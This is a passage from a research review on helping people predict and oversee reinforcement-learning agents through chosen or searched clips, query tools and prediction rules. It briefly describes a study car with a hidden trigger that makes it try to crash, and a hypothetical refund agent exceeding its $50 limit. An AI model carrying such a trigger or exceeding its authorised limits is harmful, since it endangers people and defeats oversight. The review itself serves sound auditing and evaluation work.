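1. Run the trained agent in its usual environment and pause it at a random moment.
2. Let a second policy, the explorer, steer the agent somewhere else for a fixed number of steps.
3. Return control to the agent and record what it does from there.
4. Show the recordings to the reviewer.

The explorer uses only valid actions, so every state it finds is reachable. Placing the agent in a random state would be simpler, but that state might be unreachable, such as one inside a sealed room. By default, the explorer spreads its visits evenly over the reachable states, but a tester who expects the agent to stay near its usual path can limit the explorer to a certain distance from that path.

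The clips should help when the agent starts from a new but reachable place. They should also help when a small part of the environment changes, such as one slippery tile that sends the robot off course, because they show what the robot does once it is off course. They are unlikely to help if every floor becomes slippery, since the robot will then move differently everywhere.

Frost and colleagues trained an agent in their four-room grid, where it usually succeeded when it started in the top left room. Each participant watched ten clips and then answered ten questions. One group saw random clips from that room, another saw moments when the agent was most certain of its action, and the third saw clips recorded after the explorer had moved the agent.

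In the first task, 30 people saw the agent in another room, where it usually failed, and chose its true behavior from three possible continuations. One of the wrong options always reached the goal, and the other failed in a visibly different way. In the second task, 57 other participants predicted whether each of two agents would succeed from starting points in all four rooms. One agent could succeed only from the top left room, and the other only from the bottom right.

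| Clips shown | Picked the true behavior | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Most certain moments | 15% | 64% |
| After exploration | 36% | 69% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

In the first task, the third group did significantly better than the other two, but hardly better than chance. Ten people answering ten questions each would get about 33 of 100 right by guessing, give or take 5, so the third group's score of 36 is no evidence that they had learned how the agent behaves in the new room.

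The scores of 4 and 15 percent are more informative, because people guessing without having seen any clips would have scored much higher. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Anyone who believed this after watching ten successful clips would choose the continuation that reached the goal. The searched clips therefore seem to have prevented a mistake that the ordinary clips encouraged. A reviewer who has watched 20 flawless deliveries may likewise assume that the agent will handle the locked door.

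The differences in the second task were not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference. It had about 200 answers per group and would have needed about 1,000 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of six points. Every group also scored below 75 percent. Each agent succeeded from only one room in four, so someone who always answered "fail" would have scored 75 percent if the questions covered the rooms evenly.

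The conditions also favored the method, because the researchers wrote the explorer by hand for a simple grid, where it could pick any reachable square and walk there. An explorer that has to learn its way around a complicated building would probably miss some places. On the other hand, the participants were online workers with little time and probably little experience of such agents. Frost and colleagues suggest testing the method with developers, who could study the clips for longer.

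### Scenarios where two robots differ

People did far better in a study where they only had to pick the better of two robots. In *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023) compared three versions of a robot that crosses a crowd of ten simulated people. The versions came from different points in training and had average rewards of 10, 16.5 and 21.5.

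Their program runs two versions side by side and controls the crowd, which moves in the same way for both. It looks for crowd movements that make the robots behave as differently as possible. At each step, it scores the difference between their actions:

dₐ = Σᵢ (aᵢ − a′ᵢ)²

Here aᵢ and a′ᵢ are the components of the two robots' actions, such as their speeds in each direction. If one robot moves east at 1 meter per second and the other north at the same speed, dₐ is 1² + 1² = 2.

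This score alone could be high for a useless clip. If one robot steps left and then right while the other steps right and then left, their actions differ at every step, but both end where they started. The program therefore adds the squared difference between their final states when either robot reaches its goal. Monte Carlo tree search tries many sequences of crowd movements and concentrates on the ones that score well. The reviewer sees the run with the highest total.

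Forty people compared three robots in pairs and then ranked them. As a baseline, the researchers also used clips in which the crowd moved at random.

| Task | Random crowds | Searched crowds | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two robots | 54% | 95% | 50% |
| Rank all three correctly | 30% | 65% | 17% |

Search helped most with robots that were close in ability. About 80 percent of participants agreed after watching the searched clips that it was easy to tell their top-ranked robot from their second-ranked one, compared with 35 percent after the random clips. For the second-ranked and worst robots, the random clips did at least as well, with 80 percent agreeing after the random clips and about 70 percent after the searched ones. Two good robots handle most crowds similarly, so a random clip rarely shows a difference.

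These are large effects, but they depend on a handful of clips, one for each pair of robots and starting position. The search looks for a large difference between the robots, regardless of which one does better. If the weaker robot does better in one unusual crowd, the program may select that crowd, and reviewers will confidently choose the wrong robot. A tester can guard against this by measuring both robots' average performance over many random runs and showing the result next to the clip.

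Choosing the better robot is also a different skill from predicting what it will do. In Huber and colleagues' Pacman study, generated images helped people understand the agents' goals but did not help them choose between the agents. Du and colleagues found that people could choose between the robots, but did not ask them to predict how either robot would behave in a new crowd.

### Only the best moments or only the worst

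A reviewer who sees only an agent's failures may misjudge it as badly as one who sees only its successes. The user study in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* shows this for passive summaries. Sequeira and Gervasio used three Frogger agents. The best reached level 4.6 on average. Another could see cars from so far away that it crossed the road too cautiously and reached only level 2. The third, which had the huge penalty for drowning, never got past level 1.

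The analysis covers the answers of 77 people, each of whom saw six of eleven kinds of summary. Most kinds consisted of four clips of about five seconds each. The participants believed they were watching human players, and rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether each needed help. The table shows how far their relative ratings of the three agents were from the agents' relative performance, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is as wrong as possible.

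| Clips shown | Who can reach advanced levels | Who needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable moments only | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Unfavorable moments only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half favorable, half unfavorable | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Common situations only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half common, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each of six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |

People who saw only common situations knew which agents could get furthest but not which ones needed help, and the reverse was true for people who saw only rare situations. People who saw half common and half rare situations, in the same number of clips, answered both questions nearly correctly.

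Unfavorable clips mattered most for the overcautious agent, whose weakness hardly showed in favorable ones. When asked where it needed practice, people were far off after favorable clips (0.47 on a similar scale) and nearly right after unfavorable ones (0.08). But people who saw only unfavorable clips underrated the best agent and believed that all three agents failed about equally.

Mixing good and bad clips doesn't always help, though. When people judged where the best agent needed practice, their error was 0.01 after favorable clips but 0.47 after a mixture of favorable and unfavorable ones. The summary with one clip of every type also did badly, even though it had six clips and most others had four. Half of its clips showed rare or difficult moments that were not labeled as unusual. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding captions and performance figures to such summaries, but did not test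 this.

None of the summaries revealed that the third agent's main difficulty was jumping onto the logs, and people thought it needed practice everywhere. The agent stayed on the bank, so its clips never showed it on a log. An explorer like the one Frost and colleagues used could have steered it onto a log to show people what it did there.

### Letting reviewers choose the clips

A reviewer with a specific suspicion may have to sit through many irrelevant clips before one of them tests it. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, describe a system in which the reviewer instead asks for clips. The reviewer uses menus to specify how a clip should begin and end and what should happen in between. The system translates these choices into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For the delivery robot, a query might be:

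northwest ∧ (¬northeast U southeast)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and U means "until". The query matches clips in which the robot starts in the northwest room and stays out of the northeast room until it reaches the southeast one.

The system first labels every recorded frame with simple facts, such as which room the robot is in. It then reads the frames in order until it reaches the end of a stretch that matches the query, and reads backward from there to find where the stretch began. It reads each recording at most twice, and a search took about 0.2 seconds on average.

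Laypeople could use the system after about ten minutes of training. A study recruited 40 people and asked them to match queries with clips or descriptions, choosing from four answers each time. On most of these questions, about 90 percent chose correctly. Most mistakes came from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip or confusing "behind" with "in front of".

In a second study, 13 graduate students investigated a simulated car that drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, then tried to crash into other cars. The students saw two clips of this and guessed what triggered the change. To check their guesses, eight used ASQ-IT and five could browse 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips. Their answers scored between 0 and 3 points.

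| System | First guess | Final answer | Exact trigger found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 of 8 people |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 people |

The difference in final scores could easily be due to chance with so few people. The HIGHLIGHTS group also started with better guesses, so it had more room to fall. But the interviews suggest that its scores fell because students could not ask for clips that would test their ideas. Three of the five had thought of the right trigger and then gave it up for a vaguer answer, and one of them said that even 100 more videos of the same behavior would not help. ASQ-IT users could, for example, look for the car in the second lane without another car below it and see whether it still went out of control.

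ASQ-IT searches only recorded clips, but some of its users wanted to see new scenarios. One student wrote a query to challenge the car with a difficult lane change and see whether it would crash, and the experimenter had to explain that the system could show only what had already happened. Laypeople wanted to see how the car would react to obstacles and emergency vehicles.

A query that returns nothing is also ambiguous. If a reviewer asks for clips of the delivery robot in the northeast room and gets none, the robot may be avoiding the room or may never have had a reason to enter it. The system could pass such a query to a scenario search, which would look for a setting where the robot does enter the room, such as one where the southwest door is locked. Amitai and colleagues did not build this feature.

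### Rules for what an agent should never expect

Some agents plan by predicting the result of each possible action. A reviewer can check those predictions directly, before a wrong one leads to a visible failure. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai et al., 2022) adapts CheckList, a method for testing language software, to an agent of this kind. The agent plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players buy buildings whose troops march along two lanes to attack the other player's bases. Before each wave of troops, the agent builds a tree of possible purchases and their predicted results, looking two waves ahead.

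The reviewer writes a rule describing something that should never appear in the tree. The interface counts the matches at each decision in the game and highlights them in the tree. There are three types of rule:

- **One state:** the agent predicts troops of a type that no building on the field can produce.
- **A change between states:** the agent predicts that a base will regain health, which the game does not allow.
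- **Symmetry:** swapping the two lanes in the starting state does not swap them in the prediction.

To check the third type, the program edits recorded states and runs the agent's model on the edited versions, which may never have occurred in a game.

The agent's developers tried the interface on a game the agent had lost, although it won 80 to 90 percent of its games against other agents. In about a quarter of its predicted changes (26,540 of 103,520), the agent wrongly predicted that the enemy's top base would regain health. In another 6,311, it predicted that a base would lose health even though there were no troops to attack it. These errors show that the agent had not learned some basic rules. They may not have caused the loss, because a wrong prediction affects play only if it changes which purchase looks best.

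Lam and colleagues then gave the interface to seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen the game. After a 30-minute tutorial, the students wrote 126 rules in the rest of a two-hour session. Ninety-eight were correct, 12 described things that are usually true, and 16 were wrong. In about one rule in eight, then, the reviewer would have blamed the agent for their own misunderstanding. More than two thirds of the usable rules were the students' own ideas, not adaptations of examples. One student discovered that the agent could still predict a chance of winning in a lane where it had already lost its base.

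One student wrote 41 usable rules, most of which checked the limits of a few quantities, while another wrote only 13 but covered ten of the 15 kinds of error the researchers identified. This suggests that several reviewers will find more flaws than one reviewer working longer. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether students who only watched the game would have found the same flaws. The method also requires predictions that people can read, which many agents don't produce.

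### Changing one thing before changing everything

The order of the examples may matter as well as the choice. Booth, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, apply two theories from research on education to this problem. One of them, variation theory, holds that people learn what matters by seeing it change while other things stay the same. It recommends four steps, which would look like this for the southwest door:

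1. **Repetition:** show the same delivery more than once with the door open.
2. **Contrast:** lock the door and change nothing else.
3. **Generalization:** keep the door locked and vary the furniture, the people and the robot's starting position.
4. **Fusion:** vary everything, as in real use.

The second step shows the reviewer that the door makes the difference, and the third shows that this holds in many layouts. A reviewer who starts with ten failures in ten different layouts has to work out what they have in common, and might blame the crowds or the furniture. According to *How to Understand Your Robot* (Booth, Sharma et al., 2021), people can still learn out of this order, and someone who already recognizes the important feature can often skip straight to generalization.

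The other theory, analogical transfer, explains how people learn from comparisons. In one mathematics study, students learned more from seeing two solutions together than one after the other. Clips of the open and the locked door should therefore run side by side, or one on top of the other, from the same starting position. Some researchers have asked people to compare clips that began and ended in different places, which makes the comparison needlessly hard.

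Booth and colleagues also warn against showing only extremes. A robot arm seldom stretches to the limit of its reach, so someone who has to work next to one and has only seen it fully extended would learn to keep an unnecessarily large distance.

Evidence for the four steps comes mainly from classrooms. None of the 35 robot papers that Booth and colleagues reviewed followed the whole sequence. One experiment in the review tested something close to generalization by showing people a robot arm's movements toward many different goals. This improved their predictions of its movements, but less than the experimenters had expected.

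### What users learn about language-model agents

Users of language-model agents often have no summary and learn by trying them. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that people generally didn't know what to expect when they gave an agent a task. They learned by trial and error, and what they learned applied only to the task at hand. The numerical comparisons involved only 9 to 13 people per task and agent, but the observation suggests that searched scenarios could show users an agent's likely mistakes before the agent makes them on the users' own files.

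*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes a study in which participants read about five types of agent failure, one at a time, each with a definition and a short example. They then said how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks in the future. Their answers measure trust, which can change without their predictions becoming more accurate.

A study of prediction could instead follow Frost and colleagues' design. Reviewers of the refund agent would read ten transcripts, chosen at random or by an automated auditor. They would then read the beginning of a new conversation and predict whether the agent will exceed its $50 limit. Each scenario would need several runs, because the agent may respond differently each time. The correct answer would then be the percentage of runs in which the agent exceeds the limit, and reviewers could predict that percentage.

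### A display for the delivery robot

These studies suggest showing reviewers a mixture of typical, varied and failing cases. For the delivery robot, a display could look like this:

1. **Two ordinary deliveries**, drawn at random. The caption gives the robot's overall success rate and the conditions in which the tester measured it.
2. **One delivery with the southwest door open and then locked**, side by side, with everything else the same. The caption says that the door is locked in one delivery in 1,000, or about once every five days.
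3. **Three more deliveries with the door locked**, in different layouts. If the robot succeeds in any layout, at least one clip should show that.
4. **Other failures**, such as the trolley, with the most frequent first. Severe failures appear even if they are very rare.
5. **A search box** where the reviewer can ask for other clips or describe a new scenario to run.

Before each clip, the display prompts the reviewer to predict what will happen. If the reviewer keeps making wrong predictions about crowds, the display shows more clips with crowds.

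The captions are essential, since as many as four of the first seven clips show the robot going in circles. Showing the true proportion with clips alone would require 999 successful deliveries for every failure. When a search doesn't provide a failure rate, the caption should say the frequency is unknown.

Researchers have tested some of these parts, though seldom with searched scenarios:

| Part of the display | Evidence from studies with people |
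|---|---|
| Common and rare cases together | Helped people compare three Frogger agents, using recorded clips only (Sequeira and Gervasio) |
| Clips from unfamiliar places | Helped in one of two tasks, but accuracy was close to guessing (Frost and colleagues) |
| Two robots in the same searched scenario | Greatly helped people pick the better robot (Du and colleagues) |
| Clips on request | Promising in a study of 13 students (Amitai and colleagues) |
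| Questions that adapt to the reviewer's answers | Reduced errors in Lee, Simmons and Admoni's teaching study |
| One change first, then varied layouts | Supported by classroom research, but no robot paper in the review followed the full sequence (Booth and colleagues) |
| Captions with frequencies | Proposed but not tested (Sequeira and Gervasio) |

None of these studies tested the parts together, and combining them could cause new problems, as it did in the Frogger summary that included one clip of every type.

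Researchers could test the whole display by comparing it with a passive summary that takes equally long to watch. They should report how accurately people predict ordinary and rare scenarios separately. Otherwise, someone who always predicts success will be correct for 99.9 percent of the deliveries and seem to understand the robot very well. Researchers should also ask people to estimate how often the robot fails, since someone might correctly predict that it will fail at the locked door but still believe that this happens every day.

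A third question could ask why the robot failed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a way to score the answers. Participants watch an agent fail to make coffee because someone has changed its environment. They identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what happened to it, so a random guess is right one time in 16. For the delivery robot, the objects could include the door, the trolley and the crowd. Another group could see the same clips without the frequencies, to show how much the frequencies help reviewers answer.
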